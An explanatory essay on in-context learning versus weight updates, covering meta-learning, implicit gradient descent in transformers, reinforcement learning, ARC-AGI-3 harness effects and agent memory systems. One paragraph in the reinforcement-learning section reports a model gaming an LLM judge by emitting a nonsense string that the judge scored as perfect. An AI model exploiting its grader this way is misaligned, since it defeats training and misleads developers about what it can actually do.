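*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how gradient descent can find a learning procedure. An agent trained in one maze learns the way through that maze, but an agent that has some form of memory and trains on a broad class of mazes learns a strategy for exploring mazes it has never seen. Researchers call this memory-based meta-learning. Training changes the weights over many tasks. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the agent uses its memory to adapt within each new task.

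Laplace's coin problem shows how training can produce a network that learns from its context with fixed weights. Suppose a training program repeatedly picks a coin with a random bias, with every value equally likely, and tosses it many times while a network predicts each toss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. Among training sequences that begin with 8 heads in 10 tosses, coins that favour heads are overrepresented, and the eleventh toss comes up heads three times in four. The network can't see the bias, so it gets the lowest average loss by answering 0.75. The same reasoning applies to any other count of *k* heads in *n* tosses, and a network with enough capacity and training ends up close to (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), although nobody programmed the formula into it.

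Ortega and colleagues work through the more general case of dice with any number of sides. They show that the ideal result of such training is Bayesian prediction, which weights every possible source of the data by how well it has predicted so far, as well as how likely it was at the start. Not knowing the source at first adds little to the total loss. If the source is one of a thousand equally likely dice, the total extra loss, compared with someone who knew the die from the start, never exceeds about 10 bits, however long the sequence is. For dice, the network needs to keep track of only how often each side has come up.

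Training also determines which continuations the learner treats as plausible. After 1, 2, 3, 4, most people expect 5, but Ortega and colleagues give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 29. A network trained mainly on such polynomials would presumably predict 29. Similarly, the guarantee about extra loss holds only if the learner gives some weight to the true source. It doesn't cover weather predictions by a network trained only on coins and dice.

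In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on prediction tasks and on bandits, in which an agent chooses among levers with unknown payouts. The trained networks behaved like the ideal Bayesian agents. The two kinds of agent also had similar internal structures, in the sense that one could approximately simulate the other.

Pretraining a language model resembles this procedure on a far larger scale. Every document has a subject, a style and an author that the model has to infer from the earlier tokens to predict the later ones. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect some in-context learning from ordinary pretraining. It also suggests that this learning will work best on material that resembles the training data.

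### A gradient step inside a forward pass

The theory does not specify how a network carries out its learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) describes one way for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers compare each token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the closer the match, the more of the other token's value they add to the first token. The paper shows that a simplified attention layer can use this mechanism to perform a step of gradient descent on examples in its context.

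Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is what goes with 3. A programmer could fit a one-weight model *w*·*x* to the pairs, starting from *w* = 0 with a step size of 0.2 on the summed loss. Both predictions start at zero, so the errors are the targets themselves, and the step moves *w* to

0.2 · (2·1 + 4·2) = 2

The answer for an input of 3 is then 2·3 = 6. An attention layer can get there without ever computing *w*. It multiplies the input of each pair by the input of the question, multiplies the result by the pair's target and by the step size, and adds up:

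0.2 · 2 · (1·3) + 0.2 · 4 · (2·3) = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6

The product of the two inputs is the comparison of key and query, and the target is the value. The arithmetic is the same in a different order. The layer's weights encode this procedure and the step size, and they stay the same for every set of pairs. With a step size of 0.1, one layer would reach only 3. A second layer could take another step and reach 4.5. The number of layers therefore limits the number of steps in this construction.

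To test whether training finds such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained attention layers on regression problems. Each problem had a new random rule linking inputs to outputs, and ten examples with ten input numbers each. A single trained layer performed the same as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction apart from rescalings that don't affect its output. Deeper networks sometimes did better than plain gradient descent because they had also learned a correction to the steps.

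These networks were very different from a language model. Von Oswald and colleagues removed softmax, a standard operation, from the attention layer for the construction, and their examples were lists of numbers. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn in context.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something that holds for ordinary attention as well. In a transformer block, the output of attention goes into a small network with weights of its own. They showed that whatever a context does to the input of this network, a change in the network's first layer of weights would have had exactly the same effect. The smallest such change is

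Δ*W* = (*W* · δ*A*) · *A*ᵀ / ‖*A*‖²

Here *W* is the weight matrix, *A* is attention's output for the current token without the context, δ*A* is the change in that output when the context is added, and *A*ᵀ is *A* written as a row. In an example with single numbers, if the weight is 2 and attention outputs 1 without the context and 1.5 with it, the next layer gets 2 · 1.5 = 3 with the context. The formula gives Δ*W* = (2 · 0.5) · 1/1 = 1, which raises the weight to 3, and the new weight produces the same result without the context, 3 · 1 = 3. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, the results with the context and the original weights matched those without the context and with the changed weights to about one part in a million.

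For any one token, a block with a context behaves exactly like a block with different weights and no context. This weakens Sutton's defence of premise 2, that the weights never change. If changing the weights would have counted as learning, it is hard to see why producing the same output from the context shouldn't.

The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it holds even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and can't learn anything useful from its context. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the effect of successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of added changes can be written that way with a suitably chosen loss. Their experiments are better evidence, though they again tested only regression on lists of numbers. They gave a trained transformer some examples in context, and separately fine-tuned its weights on the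 same examples by real gradient descent. The error on new questions fell in much the same way, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

The equivalent weight change differs for every token, so in general no single change can reproduce the context's effect exactly. The equivalent change also disappears when the context is removed. By contrast, fast-weight methods alter some of the model's actual weights while it processes its input.

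### Byrnes on learning that lasts for years

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a transformer with fixed weights can imitate a few steps of weight updates, citing von Oswald and colleagues. But he denies that it can imitate the millions of steps it takes a learner to become an expert.

Byrnes's standard examples are the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error, and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Both began with random weights, kept building new skills on old ones, and found strategies that nobody had shown them. Byrnes thinks the human brain learns in broadly the same way. He says no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert.

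Suppose a transformer is trained to predict each move a deep Q-network makes while learning the game Breakout over a million steps. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it keep playing by predicting the next move. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving for another ten million moves, until it played in ways the deep Q-network never had. An ideal imitator would, because it would evaluate every possible program as an explanation of the moves, including the deep Q-network with its rule for updating weights. But that imitator, like AIXI, would need unlimited computation. A real transformer can only use whichever of its possible forward passes best fits the moves. Byrnes thinks no realistic forward pass can contain a second learning algorithm that runs for millions of steps. The only practical way to find the result of those steps is to carry them out, and a computer that does so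 is running the original algorithm instead of imitating it. He therefore expects a language model to imitate a person before or after a month of study, but not the growth that comes from years of study in a new field.

The claim that the steps must be carried out seems too strong as a general rule. A program that learned a coin's bias by gradient descent would need many small steps to get close to what Laplace's rule gives in one division, and meta-trained networks find shortcuts of this kind. In the discussion of Byrnes's argument, one reader described a small recurrent network that had learned to imitate a standard strategy for bandits over 50 steps and, with its weights fixed, kept learning up to step 100. However, these shortcuts work because a few counts capture everything relevant about the past. Nobody knows of a comparably short summary for what a deep Q-network learns in a million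 steps, let alone what a person learns in 20 years, so Byrnes's argument is much stronger in those cases than for coins and bandits.

Some researchers have trained transformers on the complete learning histories of other agents (the "teachers"), and report that the transformers then improve at new tasks with fixed weights. Byrnes thinks most of this work does not distinguish learning how to learn from learning what the teacher eventually learned. Someone who has watched a friend take an hour to beat a difficult opponent in a video game may beat the same opponent in five minutes by copying the winning strategy. Byrnes asks for a case in which the transformer scores higher than its teacher ever did, in the same game, with a strategy the teacher never used. One critic offered a published graph as an example, but later agreed that they had misread it. The transformer had probably trained on a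 much longer stretch of the teacher's history than the graph showed.

Byrnes extends the argument to language models by imagining one trained on text with all linear algebra removed. Its users put several textbooks on the subject into its context and ask questions that go beyond them. He predicts it would fail, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and a transformer has to build up all these ideas in one pass through a limited number of layers. For the next token, it starts again at the first layer with the same weights, and understands the books no better than before. A human reader changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she can understand pages that made no sense to her at first.

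The best reply is that a language model can write down what its last layers have worked out, and its first layers can then read it on the next pass, so a long chain of reasoning can go deeper than any single pass. Byrnes answers that the new sentence is just more text to read, like another line in a textbook, and that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered a matrix. His critic thinks such a text may well exist for some model in the near future. A model could learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try another when the first one doesn't help. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. It would be expensive, but it would test his view much more directly than further argument about what a forward pass can contain.

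Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher to imitate. If a task takes thousands of steps, a model that learns from its early mistakes will collect more reward by the end, so the training favours learning within the context. Byrnes extends his claim to this case, arguing that no form of training can instil long-term learning in a network whose weights then stay fixed, because the missing steps take just as much computation wherever the training signal comes from. That is consistent, but it means the argument is no longer really about imitation. Another critic argued that the limit comes from the transformer's fixed depth rather than from imitation, and that a network with a large internal state could in principle get past it. Byrnes agrees that it could, but doubts that training would ever find such a network.

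A critic also asked Byrnes why his argument wouldn't have ruled out what models already do. Ten years ago, the critic suggested, it would have seemed just as unlikely that a transformer could imitate eight hours of expert programming in an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that the model isn't really learning in this case, because it has read billions of lines of code and only has to recombine what it knows. He may be right, but his reply makes his position harder to test, since he can describe almost any success as recombination.

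Even if Byrnes is right, only the practical version of premise 2 holds, and the strong conclusion doesn't follow. He expects that someone will eventually build a system that keeps learning, and that it may well do so by using gradient descent to update its weights.

### Learning new rules from supplied material

Dherin and colleagues mention a long-running dispute over whether a model learns anything from examples in a prompt, or only uses them to identify a task it learned in training. Testing models on material they could not have seen in training helps to settle this. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts full of such material, including the laws of fictional countries, new programming languages and manuals for invented products. The experts also wrote 1,899 tasks that a model can solve only by using the context. Each context and its tasks took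 them about 20 hours. *CL-bench* gives the model all the material it needs, whereas in ARC-AGI-3's games the model has to discover the rules by playing.

Without the contexts, the model checked solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, the ten models tested solved 17.2% on average, and GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%. Steering towards old knowledge can't explain these results, so models with frozen weights do learn new things from a context, though they did it badly in this test.

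The strict scoring makes the results look worse. Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no requirements on average, and an answer that misses even one counts as a failure. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. More than a third of GPT-5.1's failures also involved the wrong format. But the model ignored something in the context in 55% of its failures and misapplied something in 62%, and many failures involved both.

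One task involved the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. A user demanded that Gemini 3 Pro launch a drone with hazardous cargo in gusting wind, using a command that would skip the safety checks. The model noticed that no such command existed and correctly refused. But the alternative it offered left out the airspace clearance request the manual required, and didn't specify the drone or its destination. The response met two of the four requirements. A new employee with the manual open might also have missed the clearance request, but would probably have entered the destination.

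The models did best where they had to look up and apply explicit provisions. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rule systems. The models did worst, averaging 11.8%, where they had to work out a pattern from data or operate in a simulated environment. This fits Byrnes's expectation that models use new facts more easily than they build new understanding, but the evidence is weak, since people also find it harder to discover a law than to apply one.

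Every model that Dou and colleagues plotted also succeeded less often as the input got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined most steeply, by more than 20% between inputs of under 15,000 tokens and the longest ones. They describe the longest inputs as over 120,000 tokens but elsewhere give a maximum of 65,000, so the upper limit is unclear. Length may not be the only cause of the decline. The tasks on discovering patterns had the longest inputs on average, about 16,700 tokens against 8,300 for those on specialist knowledge, and they were also the hardest. Still, if a learner can store new experience only in its context, it is a serious problem that its performance declines as that experience accumulates.

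Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored lower, at 18.1%. Companies have since released much stronger models, so these percentages are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) suggests that the difficulty does not come from how the context is presented. It compared twelve existing methods for helping models learn from contexts on the same benchmark and found at most limited gains over giving the model the full text. The researchers could trace 95.5% of the specification items they examined (roughly, the demands that a task places on an answer) to something in the task or the context, so the models had the information but failed to use it.

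In-context learning did comparatively well in a test of improvement over time. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* runs systems through six sequences of related tasks, 301 tasks in all, and rewards systems for using earlier experience. On its mid-2026 leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ordinary in-context learning ranked first of twelve systems. The same model inside Claude Code, a more elaborate setup, came third and cost more to run. But the winner's average reward was only 0.196, and the top three were within about 0.01 of one another, so the ranking mainly shows that no system tested was clearly better than ordinary in-context learning.

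### The same fact in context and in weights

One way to address the limits of in-context learning is to write what the model has learned into its weights. Dherin and colleagues tried a small version of this with a one-layer transformer. The weight change equivalent to the context differs from question to question, so they computed it for a sample of questions and looked for a single fixed change that came close to all of them. With a small sample, the fixed change worked for those questions but failed on others. As the sample grew towards 100, its accuracy on unseen questions came close to that of the full context. For regression problems, then, a context can be turned into a lasting weight change with little loss of accuracy, provided that the change is based on enough different questions.

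For a single fact, such as the start of a company's financial year, a language model with frozen weights can learn better from one line of context than it would from a change to its weights, as long as the line stays in the context. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that a certain person had composed a certain piece of music. The models could name the piece when asked about the person, but when asked who had composed the piece, they did no better than if they had never read the sentence. Gradient descent had made the fact permanent, but only in the direction in which the sentence stated it. With the sentence in its context, a model can answer both questions.

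## Trial and error in people and in models

People acquire much of their skill by trying something, comparing the outcome with what they expected, and adjusting. A user can tell an assistant when the financial year starts, but a child can't learn to ride a bicycle from an explanation alone. Patel's saxophone student learns by trial and error, and Sutton complains that language models don't.

### Learning from prediction errors

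In the simplest mathematical account of trial and error, the learner keeps a number *V* for each action, the reward it expects from that action. After acting, it gets a reward *r* and moves *V* part of the way towards it:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

The difference *r* − *V* is the prediction error, and *α* is the learning rate. Suppose a monkey gets a drop of juice, counted as a reward of 1, each time it presses a lever. It expects nothing at first, so *V* starts at 0, and *α* is 0.3. The first drop raises *V* to 0.30, the second to 0.51 and the third to 0.66. Each drop changes *V* less than the one before because it surprises the monkey less. If the fourth press brings no juice, *V* falls to 0.46. A monkey that prefers actions with a higher *V* will tend to repeat what has worked. A gradient step on the one-weight network with an input of 1 follows the same arithmetic, removing a fixed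 share of the remaining error each time.

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin showed that animals need surprise to learn, not just two events that occur together. He taught rats that a noise came before a shock, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned little about the light, although it too came before every shock. The noise already predicted the shock, so there was no prediction error to learn from.

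Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues later found a brain signal that behaves like this error. They recorded from monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. An unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice followed the light, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment the juice was due.

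The simple rule doesn't explain why the burst moves to the light. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the recordings match temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton had developed in the 1980s. It also counts a change in what the learner expects as part of the error:

error = *r* + *V*(next moment) − *V*(this moment)

The monkey expects nothing before the light comes on and a reward of 1 afterward, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Few learning algorithms match brain recordings so closely, although later researchers found dopamine neurons that also respond to movement and novelty.

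### Reinforcement learning before release

Developers use a related rule when they train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many scored attempts at each problem. In its basic form, the policy gradient, the change from one attempt is

Δ*θ* = *η* · (*R* − *b*) · ∇log *π*(attempt)

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *η* for the step size and *R* for the attempt's score. The baseline *b* is the expected score, for instance the average over all attempts at the same problem, so *R* − *b* is again a prediction error. The model gave the attempt probability *π*(attempt), and the last factor is the direction to move the weights to raise the logarithm of that probability.

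Suppose a model can solve a problem by method A, which always works, or method B, which never does. A single weight *w* sets the probability of A at 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). If *w* starts at 0, the model picks A half the time and its average score is 0.5. An attempt with A scores 0.5 above that average, and the gradient is 0.5. With a step size of 1, *w* rises by 0.25 and the probability of A rises to 0.56. An attempt with B scores 0.5 below the average and has a gradient of −0.5, so *w* also rises by 0.25. Developers repeat such updates over many problems, then stop and release the weights.

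A real attempt may contain thousands of tokens, and the formula multiplies every token's gradient by the same *R* − *b*. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, criticised this in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He imagines a hundred attempts at a maths problem, of which three reach the right answer, so the baseline is 0.03. Every token in the three successes gets a multiplier of 0.97, including tokens from wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. Every token in the 97 failures gets −0.03, including any correct steps. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". With a 3% success rate, learning whether an attempt was right or wrong provides only about 0.19 bits of information on average.

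Wrong turns appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so errors in assigning credit tend to average out, but only over a great many attempts. Karpathy still thinks reinforcement learning is better than what came before it. A model that only imitates people needs their solutions to learn from, whereas reinforcement learning can find solutions that no person would have thought of.

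Scoring each step of an attempt would provide more information, but somebody has to decide how to score a half-finished solution. Companies have tried using a second language model as the judge, and Karpathy describes how this can go wrong. In one training run the scores suddenly became perfect, as if the model could solve any math problem. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had never seen this string in training and happened to give it full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will have other weaknesses that the model can learn to exploit.

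### How a person's practice differs

In reinforcement learning, engineers choose the problems and write the program that scores the answers. A toddler can learn about a new toy without either. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes how the child may try things at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and imagine what else the toy could do. People also spend years on tasks that teachers and employers set for them, but they can notice for themselves that something is worth learning and judge how well they did.

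People also seem to learn far more from a single attempt. Karpathy says that no person would make hundreds of attempts at one problem, and that somebody who solves it thinks back over which parts went well. Patel gives the example of a founder who finds out after ten years whether her business has succeeded. She has learned a great deal by then, but very little of it comes from spreading that one result over every decision she made. Karpathy also suggests that people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual problems, only for simple motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. This is a guess, because the dopamine recordings show that the brain has an error signal but not how much of human thinking depends on it.

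The comparison is slightly biased against the model, because people don't start from nothing either. Karpathy points out that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it cannot have learned by trial and error. That ability comes from evolution, and he regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

A cyclist who takes a bend too fast can brake earlier at the next one. During training, a model's lessons also take effect quickly, because it makes its next batch of attempts with the updated weights. After release, users usually have to wait for the next model before new lessons take effect, though Cursor Tab is an exception.

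A released snapshot's weights no longer change. People keep learning, but some of their abilities become less open to change. Dupoux and colleagues cite research on infants, who can tell monkey faces apart at six months but have lost much of this sensitivity by nine months, when they specialise in human faces. The brain is also much better at learning the sounds of a language early in life than later. This resembles freezing a model's weights, but it affects one ability at a time, and people can still learn a great deal into old age.

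### Fast learning through activity alone

So far the contrast has assumed that trial-and-error learning in people works by changing the connections in the brain, its nearest equivalent to weights. In 2018, Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that some of this learning does not require changing those connections.

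One of the experiments they wanted to explain dates from the 1940s. The psychologist Harry Harlow let monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered some food. A monkey saw the same pair for several trials and then got a new pair. At first the monkeys learned slowly. After hundreds of pairs, they guessed on the first trial and were almost always right from the second. The simple rule for *V* cannot produce this. If a monkey expects nothing from either object and finds nothing under the one it picks, there is no prediction error and both values stay at zero, so the rule doesn't favor switching to the other object, as Harlow's experienced monkeys did.

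Wang and her colleagues suggest that the brain learns in two ways. Dopamine slowly changes connections over many tasks, which trains a network centred on the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that supports planning and working memory. The trained network then learns new tasks quickly through its own activity, which carries information about recent choices and rewards from one trial to the next. To test the idea, they trained an artificial network by reinforcement learning, with its previous action and reward as part of its input. After they fixed its weights, the network handled new pairs of objects as Harlow's monkeys had, by guessing once and then choosing correctly. In another simulation, it learned faster when payoffs changed often than when they were stable, as people do. The theory of meta-learning explains why such training should produce a learner of this kind.

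The simulations show that a network can behave like this with fixed weights, but not that the monkeys' brains do. Connections between neurons can also change within seconds, and we can't tell from behaviour alone which process is responsible. Neural activity is also poorly suited to storing anything overnight. But if the theory is right, people who adapt quickly to a new task are doing something close to in-context learning, and Sutton cannot dismiss that kind of learning in machines merely because the weights stay the same. He could still argue that the slow process has to continue, and it is important in the theory too, because it teaches the network to learn fast.

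In 2023 DeepMind used the same approach on a much larger scale with AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. AdA acted in a simulated three-dimensional world where objects turned into other objects when they touched, by rules it often couldn't see. It had several tries at each task, and a transformer served as its memory of the earlier ones. DeepMind trained it on an enormous range of computer-generated tasks and then fixed its weights. On new tasks AdA experimented in its first tries, used the results in later ones, and improved about as quickly as human players did. But the new tasks came from the same simulated world as the training tasks, so AdA had learned to explore that world and couldn't be expected to explore a different one.

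### ARC-AGI-3

A harder test is to give a general-purpose language model games unlike any it has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, built such a test and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, and has to find out what the controls do, how the objects affect one another, and what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

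For each level, the score compares the model with a person near the middle of those who completed it:

level score = (person's actions / model's actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If the model needs 100 actions, it gets 1%. A model can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a game. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model may think for any length of time between them.

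The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games it kept, meaning that for each game, at least two of its ten testers completed every level on their first encounter, not that a typical person can complete all the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

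Language models scored very low at first. In the foundation's revised paper of April 2026, the best score at the March release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Someone arguing that models with frozen weights cannot learn from their own actions could have cited these scores.

In July OpenAI found that the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model, was part of the problem. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarize old messages instead of dropping them, a step it calls compaction. On the public games, the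 model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and the foundation's later tests support it.

The foundation tested OpenAI's next flagship model in September, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports, on 55 games it does not publish. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. Astra's scores depended on the harness and on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

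| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's weights were the same in all twelve conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With the Standard harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. A likely reason is that a model without hidden reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. In all these cases, Astra's score depended heavily on whether it could still read what it had worked out earlier. A model that appears unable to learn from experience may therefore have learned something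 and then lost the record of it.

Context management is only part of the explanation. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, even though it was playing the public games, which are easier. Astra also appears to be better at deciding what to write down. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for each game. One note records the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player is empty-handed and facing west. Others list the remaining moves in order.

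With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, calls this a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

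Newer versions have little room to improve. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the model was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a gain of a tenth of a point if the model used the Provider Adapter harness, but a much more important result if it used the Standard harness, because it would have managed its own memory.

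Sutton had refused to count a model's change of approach on a maths problem as learning, because nothing had happened in the world to prompt it. A game is a better answer to that objection. The model presses a key, something unexpected happens on the screen, and it revises its account of the rules and plays differently, all with frozen weights.

Byrnes could reply that the model is recombining strategies from its training, and there is some reason to take this seriously. The foundation suspects that companies trained models, on purpose or not, on large numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. When it checked Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched numbers to colours in the puzzles, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the colours. The foundation made the hidden games of the new test deliberately different from the public ones to make such training less useful, but it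 still can't rule out that a company generated thousands of similar games for practice. If one did, the model would still have to learn each new game by playing it, but like AdA, it would have trained on similar ones.

Action counts also cannot show whether people and models discover the rules in the same way. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides some material on this question by collecting remarks from people thinking aloud as they learned the games.

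A game that takes a person eight minutes is also a poor guide to learning over eight months. Its rules never change, everything relevant appears on a small grid, and the screen responds to each action at once. A podcast editor who tries a new kind of opening may wait weeks for audience figures, which also depend on the guest and the news that day, and she can't go back and try again under the same conditions. She also has to remember what she has learned through months of work on hundreds of unrelated tasks, whereas a model doesn't need to retain anything from a game after it ends. The human testers tried about nine games in a session and could carry habits from one to the next, but in the Standard harness a model's notes last for only one game. A test of longer-term learning would have to measure whether playing 49 games makes a model better at the fiftieth. ARC Prize warns that the games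 do not represent the complexity of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### A controller for learning

Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik want machines that learn over much longer periods, and in March 2026 they proposed a design with three parts. System A learns from observation, building a model of the world that predicts what comes next. Infants do this too, which is why they are surprised when an object seems to pass through a wall. System A handles huge amounts of data well, but it cannot select what it observes and is poor at distinguishing causes from coincidences. System B learns from action, as a toddler does when learning to walk. It can discover new solutions but needs many attempts.

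Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A's predictions let System B plan a move before trying it, and System A's prediction errors can serve as a reward for exploring places where its predictions are still poor. System B can collect the observations that System A needs. A child who copies another child's trick with a toy has to use both systems. She watches, tries the movement with a body of a different size, sees that it failed, and watches again.

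In a language model, pretraining corresponds roughly to System A and reinforcement learning to System B, but engineers decide when one stops and the other starts. System M, the third part, would automate these decisions. It would use signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to determine when to watch, act, or replay stored experiences, and which part should be learning. Dupoux and colleagues think current systems most lack this ability to direct their own learning. In their view, prompting still leaves the work of adaptation to the user, and recent methods that adapt models in use are minor variations on a rigid design.

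System M would stay fixed for the machine's whole life. Dupoux and colleagues compare it to what evolution builds into an animal, and propose to find it by a similar process. A computer would simulate many lifetimes, score how well each machine did, and adjust the starting design. Since each lifetime yields a single score, this might take millions of simulated lives. They call the proposal a blueprint and believe that fully autonomous learning with a broad scope is probably decades away. Nothing in the proposal counts against gradient descent, which Systems A and B could use throughout the machine's life. It therefore does not support the strong conclusion of the incompatibility argument, though Dupoux and colleagues would clearly accept the weak one.

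The claim that a deployed model learns "essentially nothing" is hard to maintain after ARC-AGI-3. Its proponents suggest testing autonomous learners by comparing how many trials people and machines need to learn a new video game. Less than six months later, Astra needed fewer actions than people did on ARC-AGI-3, which is a similar test, and as far as outsiders know it has nothing like a System M. They also suggest counting the hours of exposure a machine needs to learn a language as well as a child does. The gap on that test is still enormous. A ten-year-old has probably heard fewer than a hundred million words, whereas the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens before anyone could use it.

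## Notes and retrieval as a substitute for changing weights

Astra's shorthand notes in ARC-AGI-3 lasted for one game. If the software had saved them and reloaded them months later, Astra would have had lasting knowledge with unchanged weights, and premise 2 would be false for at least that kind of knowledge. Developers now build many agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) around this kind of external memory. It is less clear how much of what people learn on a job would fit into it.

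### From Monday's correction to Tuesday's answer

*Memento-Skills* describes the basic cycle as reading, acting and writing. The agent retrieves an entry from its store, the frozen model uses it to act, and the agent revises the store based on the result. An entry can be a sentence, a file of instructions or code that the agent can rerun.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes one such system. After a conversation, the model gets an extra turn in which it learns the outcome and writes one when–then rule. It also writes the question a future agent would ask when it needs the rule. Monday's correction might become "when someone asks for this company's quarterly sales, then start the first quarter in April", filed under "When does this company's first quarter begin?" On Tuesday the model gets the request for first-quarter sales and calls a search tool, which ranks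 the stored rules by relevance and by how useful earlier readers found them, then puts the best matches into the context. The model reads the rule and adds up sales for April to June.

Each step can fail. The model may write the rule too broadly. If it leaves out the company, for example, the agent will apply the rule to every other company. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, found mistakes of this kind in skills, the instructions and code that agents revise after each round of practice. One skill told the agent to create a summary file when a task required one. An edit changed this to creating one every time, and success rose by 5 points on the practice tasks but fell by 5 on new ones. Of the 21 finished skills that had helped on practice tasks, only five kept the whole benefit on new tasks, and three kept none of it.

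Models seem to be better at reading such files than at writing them. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports that skill files curated by people raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 points over 87 tasks. *SoK* (2026) summarises what appears to be an earlier version of the same test, in which files that models wrote for themselves lowered the success rate by 1.3 points.

The search may also miss the right note. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents had the right skill files available in several settings, but their success still dropped substantially when they had to decide what to load and pick the right files from among irrelevant ones. Loading everything avoids that choice, but the agent then has to process the extra text in every call and has less room for the task. Finally, the model may ignore the right note even when it is loaded. An agent that picks the right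 skill may use it only superficially, as *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) points out, or fail because it lacks the software it needs.

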